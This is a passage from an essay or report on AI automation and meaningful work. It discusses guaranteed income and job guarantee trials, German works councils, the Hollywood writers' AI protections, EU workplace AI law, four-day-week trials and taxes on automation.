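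### A thousand dollars a month

The largest recent American trial of a guaranteed income shows what people do when they get extra money but keep their jobs. Starting in late 2020, the non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month.

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group. Leisure increased more than any other activity. The money did not lead recipients to better jobs, even though it gave them more freedom to wait for them. A companion study found that recipients' stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but both effects had faded by the second.

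The trial's results should reassure people who fear that a guaranteed income would make everyone idle, but they are less encouraging for anyone who hopes that people would use their freedom to find more meaningful work. Either way, the trial is weak evidence about life without jobs, because most recipients kept theirs. Quitting would have been rash, since they could hardly live on $1,000 a month and knew the payments would stop.

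The Austrian pilot changed income along with work. The refugee experiment held income constant, but it took place in desperate conditions rather than in a rich country like Austria. A better trial would pay people who have lost their jobs close to their old wages for many years, and offer a random half of them work without changing their total income. Ideally, it would cover whole towns, because neighbours affect whether being out of work feels like failure. The trial would be very expensive, but choosing the wrong policy for a whole country would be very expensive too.

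### Whether the state may favour work

Even an ideal trial would leave a political question, because people want different things. Susskind distinguishes the problem of providing an income when there aren't enough jobs from the problem of providing meaning. Both policies would provide an income. Anyone who prefers guaranteed jobs for what they add beyond income is assuming that work gives people meaning and that other activities are a poor replacement. Susskind cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that people get purpose from good jobs and could not get it from redistribution.

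Susskind doubts both assumptions. He cites a survey of 17 rich countries in which only 25 percent of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what made their lives meaningful. People also find meaning in unpaid activities such as volunteering and caring for relatives.

This creates a difficulty for liberals who believe the state should be neutral about what makes a life good. As long as employers offer a wide range of jobs, the state can let people decide how much meaning they want from work. Susskind argues that the state cannot stay neutral once those jobs disappear, because it favours work if it creates jobs and favours what people do without an employer if it only sends out money.

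A policy can be neutral about what a good life is in its effects or in the reasons for it. Hardly any policy has neutral effects. A pension system, for example, encourages people to take their free time at the end of their lives, but governments' reason for setting up pensions wasn't that they thought old age was the best time for leisure. Susskind expects AI to make neutral reasons impossible, since nobody could make a complete case for guaranteed jobs or guaranteed income without some view of what a good life is.

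That seems too strong. If work reduces depression, a government can provide it for the same reason it provides counselling, without believing that working lives are better than others. It could also give everyone the same income and let them choose whether to take a job as well. Even the liberal philosopher John Rawls later wrote of society as an employer of last resort. He thought people who lack the opportunity for meaningful work lose their self-respect.

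Even when people can choose between the two, someone has to decide what the guaranteed jobs pay and which ones to fund. If the jobs paid more than the guaranteed income, some people would take them only for the money, including some who would rather be looking after their parents. Paying no more would make the choice fairer, because mostly people who valued the work would apply. But every job would still need a supervisor, tools and somewhere to work, so the town council would have to explain why it pays for a carpentry workshop and not a choir.

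A well-designed guaranteed income can support some meaningful work without officials choosing which work to fund. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI*, which used an automated system to assess 24 policies, recommends building on a negative income tax. Under this tax, the government tops up low incomes and gradually withdraws the money as people earn more. Suppose it pays €1,000 a month to someone with no earnings and takes back 50 cents for every euro she earns. A potter who makes €600 a month would then have €1,300, so she could afford to keep making pots even if she couldn't live on what they earn.

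This would help people who already know what they want to do and can do it alone. It would do less for people who want colleagues and somewhere to be each workday, as many of the workers in Jacobs apparently do.

### Finding meaning outside jobs

Some philosophers think that losing jobs could be good for people if their incomes were secure. Scripter (2026) discusses several of them in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* John Danaher, for example, argues that people can find excellence, community and status in voluntary activities and hobbies. He thinks they would do so more often if paid work didn't take up their time, and that many of these alternatives are better than the jobs.

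Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* gives the example of eighteenth-century aristocrats, who neither worked for pay nor looked to work for meaning. Their example is not much comfort to an accountant who has just lost his job. Aristocrats were born into their rank, and everyone around them saw their not working as a sign of it, while the accountant's neighbours may see his unemployment as a sign of failure.

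Retired people make a better comparison. Stevenson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, points out that rich countries have almost eliminated child labour and have lengthened retirement, and that most people consider this progress. Both changes required some people to support others who don't work. Retirement also shows that people without jobs can keep their self-respect when nobody expects them to work.

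*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though they had no job before or after. Much of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from falling short of what others expect. If so, that harm could shrink in a society where few people work. The refugees' experience suggests that such expectations can last for at least a couple of years after most of the jobs have gone. Stevenson thinks that lost status will be harder to replace than lost income.

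Scripter accepts that people can find plenty of meaning outside work, but argues that this doesn't make up for what they lose with their jobs. What a person finds meaningful depends on her history. A copywriter may have spent 25 years learning to write advertisements, and her friends and her plans for the next ten years may come from that work. She could join a choir and love it, but it would not continue the life she had been building. Scripter is most concerned about a period in which many people have lost their jobs and many others still have theirs, so that the unemployed have neither their old work nor a society that has adapted to living without work.

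This convincingly explains why "find a hobby" is a poor answer to someone who has just lost her career. It applies much less to her grandchildren, who might grow up expecting to find meaning elsewhere. It also doesn't support a general job guarantee, because working in the town's gardens would break with the copywriter's past as much as joining the choir would. If Scripter is right, the copywriter would gain more from a slower transition, or from a guaranteed job close to her old one, such as writing for local charities that could never afford her before.

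### Guaranteed jobs that a machine could do

A drawback of writing for charities is that AI could do it too, just as it could do the hospital translator's job. If the government paid the hospital to keep her on, she would have her wage, colleagues and routine, but the subsidy couldn't restore the value of making a difference, which she lost in Gans's model. It might make things worse if she came to feel that the hospital employed her for her own good.

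The refugee experiment offers some hope that people can do without this value. The researchers told workers that their records would help aid organisations plan services, but found little evidence that this purpose explained the gains in well-being. Feeling valuable to their families seems to have mattered more, and a family can be proud of a wage even if a machine could have done the work.

However, Hussam and colleagues note that the participants could have organised a similar activity themselves but had not. The work seems to have been valuable to them because an employer wanted it done. If they had learned that cameras were already counting their neighbours, the walks might have felt like busywork. People in Ariely's Lego experiment did less work when the experimenters destroyed what they had built. Researchers could test whether knowing that the work is unnecessary has a similar effect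 by repeating the refugee experiment and showing half of the workers a device that produces the same records.

A job guarantee can avoid the problem for a time by funding work that nobody else is going to do. No company was going to plan Gramatneusiedl's bike trail, so the people who worked on it made a difference, even if a machine could in theory have done the work. This holds only while machines cost too much for the town. Once AI can plan a trail for a few euros, the council could use it and pay the planners the same money to stay at home, and taxpayers may ask why it doesn't.

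Helping elderly residents should remain useful for longer. Even if a robot can bring the shopping, an old woman may prefer to walk to the shop with a neighbour who remembers her husband. But not everyone wants to keep people company for a living. Some participants in Gramatneusiedl worked as carpenters, tailors and beekeepers. If companionship were the only guaranteed job left, some of them might be happier with a guaranteed income and time to keep bees or make things on their own.

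## Who decides which tasks are automated

A guaranteed income or a guaranteed job would help the copywriter after her agency lets her go. Other policies apply while she still works there and influence which tasks the agency gives to AI and how it uses the time saved.

### When an employer has a reason to care

Suppose AI that writes first drafts would save an agency €5,000 a year per copywriter, and each copywriter would give up €8,000 a year in pay to keep drafting. Automating the drafts would then cost each copywriter the equivalent of €3,000 a year more than it saves the agency. If the copywriters can easily find jobs at agencies where people still draft, they will leave or ask for €8,000 more a year, and their employer will do better without the software.

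If every agency in town has bought the software, the copywriters have no better job to move to, so the threat of resignations might raise their pay by only €2,000. The agency would then gain €3,000 a year from automating, while each copywriter would lose €6,000.

When automation makes work less meaningful, the employer bears the loss only to the extent that workers demand higher wages, resign or miss more work. They do so somewhat. Nikolova and Cnossen found that people with more meaningful work were absent less and were willing to work to an older age. But a manager sees the saved hours in the first month and the resignations perhaps a year later, when he may attribute them to something else.

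Some employers do use the savings in ways that could improve jobs. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) surveyed managers at 440 German companies in 2025. These answers are from the companies that had become more productive by using AI.

| What the company did with the gain | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Improved products and reduced errors | 82% |
| Reduced overtime | 70% |
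| Created more challenging jobs | 68% |
| Made work less intense | 47% |
| Cut staff | 40% |

Managers have a reason to describe their own decisions favorably, and a job that seems more challenging to a manager may only seem busier to the person doing it. These companies also all had works councils, which most employers elsewhere don't have.

### German works councils

Employees of a German workplace can elect a works council to represent them. The council can block technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance until it reaches an agreement with management or a conciliation board decides the matter. Courts apply this rule even to software that could monitor people but has another purpose. Most office software records who did what and when, so a council can often use its veto to bargain for other things, such as training.

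A German works council has less power over the division of tasks than over technology that can monitor staff. Management must consult the council about planned changes to working methods, which since a 2021 reform explicitly include the use of AI, but the council cannot veto them. The reform also entitles the council to an outside expert on AI at the company's expense. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. Although the chatbot might have changed their jobs a great deal, the employer could not use it to monitor them.

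Works councils therefore mostly protect autonomy, especially against software that tracks and ranks people. If the copywriter's agency had a works council, the council could block the ranking of copywriters but could only argue against the use of AI drafts.

Many works councils are not involved when a company decides which tasks software will do and which it will leave to people. In 2025, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that only 35 percent took part in planning new technology, when those decisions are made, while 53 percent took part in introducing it. Only 17 percent had used their right to an outside expert, and 28 percent disagreed with management about what counted as AI.

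The number of companies with a specific agreement on AI rose from 4 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Those 31 were about 13 percent of the companies whose works councils the researchers interviewed. Among the 160 companies surveyed in both years, the number rose from 2 to 12, so the increase isn't just a result of different companies taking part.

There is much less evidence on whether such rights make jobs better. *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD working paper, describes a study in which workers, managers and works council representatives at three German manufacturing firms discussed how to change a simulated system for managing workers. They agreed on a design that they thought would preserve the productivity gains and improve the jobs. This is encouraging, but they were judging a simulation and had not worked under the system.

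In *Voice at Work*, the economists Harju, Jäger and Schoefer studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers at firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in company decision-making, including on boards. They found at most small improvements in job quality, and a later law on shop-floor representation had similarly limited effects. Productivity, if anything, rose slightly. This evidence suggests that worker representation does employers little harm but changes less than its supporters hope. German works councils have stronger powers over technology than the Finnish representatives had, so they might achieve more.

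### Hollywood's right to refuse AI

Studios can't make American film and television writers use AI, a protection the copywriter lacks. The writers' union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), won this right in 2023 after a 148-day strike, according to Carpenter's *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers’ new WGA contract*. A writer may use AI if the studio consents, and the studio must tell her if it gives her material that AI produced.

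AI output also doesn't count as source material under the agreement. A studio therefore can't generate a rough script, hire a writer to fix it and use the AI's version to reduce her credit. This removes one reason to give writers the job of fixing AI text, a role that people in Zhang and Amos's experiments expected to be less meaningful. The credit rule protects writers' recognition for their skills, in addition to the autonomy they get from the right to refuse AI.

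Members ratified a successor agreement in April 2026 with 90 percent in favour (WGA, 2026). It runs until May 2030 and keeps all the protections from 2023. According to the WGA's summary, studios must also notify the union if they license scripts for training a commercial AI system, and the union can ask to discuss payment for the writers. From 2027, more series will have to employ two writers besides the showrunner during production. This rule keeps writers on set among colleagues regardless of what AI can do, although it isn't about AI.

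It is hard to know whether these AI rules have made writers' work more meaningful. The industry has shrunk since 2023, and a right to refuse AI does little for a writer without a contract. The rules don't require studios to commission as many scripts as before.

The Writers Guild of America strike left writers without studio pay for nearly five months and delayed productions for everyone who works with them. Few other workers could strike this effectively. The guild has agreements with all the major studios, whereas a copywriter who went on strike would probably lose her clients to another agency.

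### What European employers have to tell workers

European Union law gives workers some rights without a strike, but these come from several laws with different gaps.

| Law | What workers get | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Notice before an employer uses a high-risk AI system, and human oversight of it | Software that falls outside the legal definition of AI |
| Platform Work Directive | Information about automated systems, human review of important decisions and a right to contest them | Everyone who doesn't work through a platform such as a delivery app |
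| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits on the use of personal data and on some automated decisions | Unreasonable targets set with lawfully collected data |

The AI Act treats systems as high-risk when employers use them to hire, promote or dismiss people, to monitor their performance, or to assign tasks based on their behaviour or personality. Software that ranks the copywriter would probably count as high-risk, but a chatbot that writes her first drafts would not, although it may change her job more.

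Even where the duty applies, an employer only has to tell workers about the system and doesn't need their agreement. Pape (2026) notes in *Towards a quality jobs act* that the AI Act places fewer obligations on employers than on the companies that provide the systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, also postponed the duties for these systems, including this one, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

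The same amendment removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies directly to high-risk systems. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and the driver has no record that would show why. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has until August 2028 to add safeguards for AI to the separate rules on machinery. In the meantime, drivers could be held responsible for an AI system's decisions that they can't examine.

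Platform workers are in a better position on paper. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive on platform work into national law, and that day the Commission was still urging them to do it "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

The next step could be a Quality Jobs Act covering ordinary employees. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked for a law on algorithmic management that would safeguard workers' autonomy and mental health as well as their data (European Parliament, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025). The Commission promised a legislative act, subject to talks with unions and employers (Agence Europe, *Algorithmic management at work*). Those talks ran until late September and covered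 making automated decisions more transparent and protecting workers from excessive monitoring (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026).

At the end of November, the responsible commissioner hoped for a proposal in early December. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) want the proposal to require employers to assess the risks to autonomy before they introduce a system, and to suspend systems that do harm. They also want unions to bargain over a system's design, because workers have no real influence if they hear about the system only shortly before it is installed.

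They cite a study by Eurofound, an EU agency, that links algorithmic monitoring of performance to more strain and exhaustion. Employers may monitor people most closely where the work is already exhausting, so a ban might reduce strain less than the link suggests. Still, a limit on monitoring would protect autonomy more directly than a notice does. Parliament's separate request for a right to training during working hours would do more to build competence, and might help the trainee copywriter more than a limit or a notice.

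### Leaving people whole tasks

An employer can also divide the work differently without any new law. The copywriter's target is ten advertisements in a six-hour day, which is too many for her to write properly. If AI writes eight routine ones and she only checks them, at ten minutes each, she has time to write one by hand in three hours and another with AI in an hour and a half. This takes 350 of her 360 minutes.

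The agency gets as many advertisements as before, and she writes one a day from beginning to end. She regains some of what Hackman and Oldham call task identity and skill variety, and she keeps in practice. If she can choose which advertisement to write herself, she also regains some autonomy.

The redesign works only if the agency doesn't raise its target. At thirty advertisements a day, checking takes five hours, and the remaining hour is too short to write one by hand. Whoever sets the target therefore decides whether the redesign lasts, so a works council or union has good reason to bargain over targets as well as software.

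Giving people real decisions can also slow their work. In *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, researchers randomly assigned members of an Asian delivery riders' union to different ways of receiving orders. Deliveries took longer when riders chose from a list that AI recommended than when AI chose for them. Riders with a choice may pick orders that pay well for the distance, which benefits them but not the customers waiting for their food.

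The people who build AI tools may not know what workers want from them. In a study by Ranjit and colleagues, described in SmarterArticles' *Automating the Joy Out of Work* (2026), 197 developers said how they would design AI for various tasks. The developers favoured polite, strict and imaginative systems, while workers who did those tasks wanted straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. An employer could cheaply learn what its staff want by asking them before buying AI tools.

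### Taxes and subsidies

Governments could instead change the prices that employers face. Suppose an hour of the copywriter's work costs the agency €40, of which €12 is tax and social contributions, and AI can do the same work for €35. The agency saves €5 by using AI. Without those charges, she would cost €28, which is €7 less than the AI, and the agency would have no financial reason to replace her.

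*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, a 2020 paper by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, estimates that the United States taxed labour at 25 to 34 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent after a tax reform. Narrowing that gap would make sense even if nobody cared about meaningful work. The main drawback is that governments get much of their revenue from taxing labour and would have to raise the money elsewhere.

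A higher tax on automation to account for lost meaning is hard to justify because it would make AI more expensive for tasks people dislike as well as those they find meaningful. A copywriter who enjoys writing headlines but hates filling in timesheets might end up keeping both tasks. A government could try to exempt tools that assist people, but the same chatbot can assist one person and replace another, and the tax office can't tell whether a trainee collaborated with it or pasted in its answer.

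Research subsidies avoid some of this problem. A government could fund tools that build competence, such as one that asks the trainee to write his own opening lines for an advertisement before it suggests any. But the trainee and his employer would still have to prefer that tool to one that writes the advertisement immediately.

### Taking the savings as time off

If AI saves a fifth of the agency's working time, the agency could dismiss two of its ten copywriters or give all ten Fridays off. In the usual four-day week, people keep their full pay and try to produce as much in 80 percent of the hours.

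The largest trial of a four-day week so far, which researchers led by Wen Fan and Juliet Schor published in July 2025, covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries. After six months, average burnout had fallen from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, and job satisfaction had risen from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale from 0 to 10, according to The Jerusalem Post. Mental and physical health also improved. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* (Armitage, Souter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 285 employees whose hours stayed the same showed no such changes.

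*Four-Day Work Week Benefits Workers, Employers, Study Says* reports that people's hours fell by only about five a week on average, less than a full working day. People whose hours fell more benefited more. According to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, well-being was still high a year after the trial began, and more than 90 percent of the companies kept the shorter week.

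However, the companies had volunteered, and employees who wanted to keep their day off had a reason to give favourable answers, so Fan and colleagues want randomised trials. They also didn't analyse productivity. Armitage and colleagues describe other trials with measures closer to productivity. Revenue stayed stable in a British trial in 2022, and profit and revenue did not change significantly in a German one in 2024. An English council maintained or improved 22 of its 24 performance indicators. Most of these employers also chose to take part, so the results may not apply to a company that has already cut its wasted time, which might have to accept lower output or hire more people.

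The trial's main results did not include meaningfulness. A shorter week gives people more control over their lives, and time for a choir or a grandparent, but it doesn't change the tasks on the other four days. It could also reduce relatedness, because companies in the trial made room for the day off partly by cutting meetings they considered unnecessary. But people slept better and felt more able to do their work, and these changes explained part of the improvement in well-being. Feeling more able to do one's work is close to a sense of competence.

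### The case against intervening

All these measures could slow the spread of useful technology. In BDA's *Competitive companies create quality jobs* (2026), German employers argue that numerous rules already cover AI at work, and that competitive companies, not regulations, create good jobs. If slower adoption reduced annual growth in output per person from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, people would be about 9 percent poorer after twenty years than otherwise. The lost income could have paid for nurses and teachers, who have some of the most meaningful jobs.

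There is little evidence on how much any of these measures would slow growth. The Finnish results suggest that worker representation wouldn't, and a right to be informed places very little burden on employers. A veto that lets every workplace delay new software for a year would probably slow growth more.

The measures also favour people who already have jobs. Employees elect a works council, but next year's trainees have no vote. If the agency promises its present copywriters that they can keep drafting, it may save money by no longer hiring beginners, who would then lose the chance to learn the work.

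Companies can also move work to places with weaker rules. They can credibly threaten to do this in advertising, where a client can quickly buy slogans from abroad, but much less so in home care, where tasks such as helping someone wash have to be done in person.

It is also hard to measure what the rules are meant to protect. Pape reports that Eurofound uses seven dimensions of job quality and an EU employment committee uses thirteen. BusinessEurope, which represents European employers, doubts that a framework for monitoring job quality would work and worries about creating a hierarchy of jobs. A direct target for meaningfulness would be even worse, because employees' scores are already close to the maximum and managers who had to raise them would pressure staff to give higher scores.

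This objection is strong against rewarding or punishing employers for how meaningful their jobs are, but weak against most of the measures above, which don't require anyone to measure meaning. It is possible to check whether a studio required a writer to use AI, or whether software sets a courier's route. Rules about control and hours are easier to enforce than rules about feelings, although they will sometimes protect work that nobody values.

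### Once AI needs no human partner

Most of these measures depend on the employer still needing people. The table shows what would happen to each if AI could do the whole job better and more cheaply by itself.

| Measure | What it depends on | Once AI needs no partner |
|---|---|---|
| Works council | Employees who can elect it | Can delay dismissals and negotiate compensation, but disappears with the staff |
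| Right to refuse AI | An employer who needs the worker | The worker can refuse, and the employer can manage without her |
| Notice and human review | Software that manages people | Still useful to whoever remains |
| Whole tasks for people | Little or no loss of output | The employer pays more for worse work |
| Tax on automation | AI that costs nearly as much as a person | The necessary tax becomes enormous |
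| Shorter week | Hours that are worth paying for | No work left to share |

A tax on AI quickly stops protecting human jobs as AI gets cheaper. If AI costs €35 an hour and a copywriter costs €40, a 15 percent tax on AI makes the copywriter cheaper. If AI costs €3, the tax would have to exceed 1,200 percent, and clients would have a strong reason to buy their advertisements from a country without it.

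Minimum staffing rules last longer because they don't depend on whether the employer needs the workers. A studio that must employ two writers during production has to pay them even if AI could do all the rewriting. But such a rule binds only companies that have signed the agreement, and, as with any guaranteed job, the writers may know that the production would manage without them.

A shorter week is useful as long as people still have some work worth doing. If AI took over half of the agency's work, the agency could cut each copywriter's week to twenty hours instead of laying off half of them, and they would all keep some practice, income and contact with colleagues. It could afford to keep paying them for forty hours only if it kept enough of the savings and competitors didn't force its prices down. If the agency needed none of their hours, their full wages would amount to a guaranteed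 income, which it would have no reason to provide.
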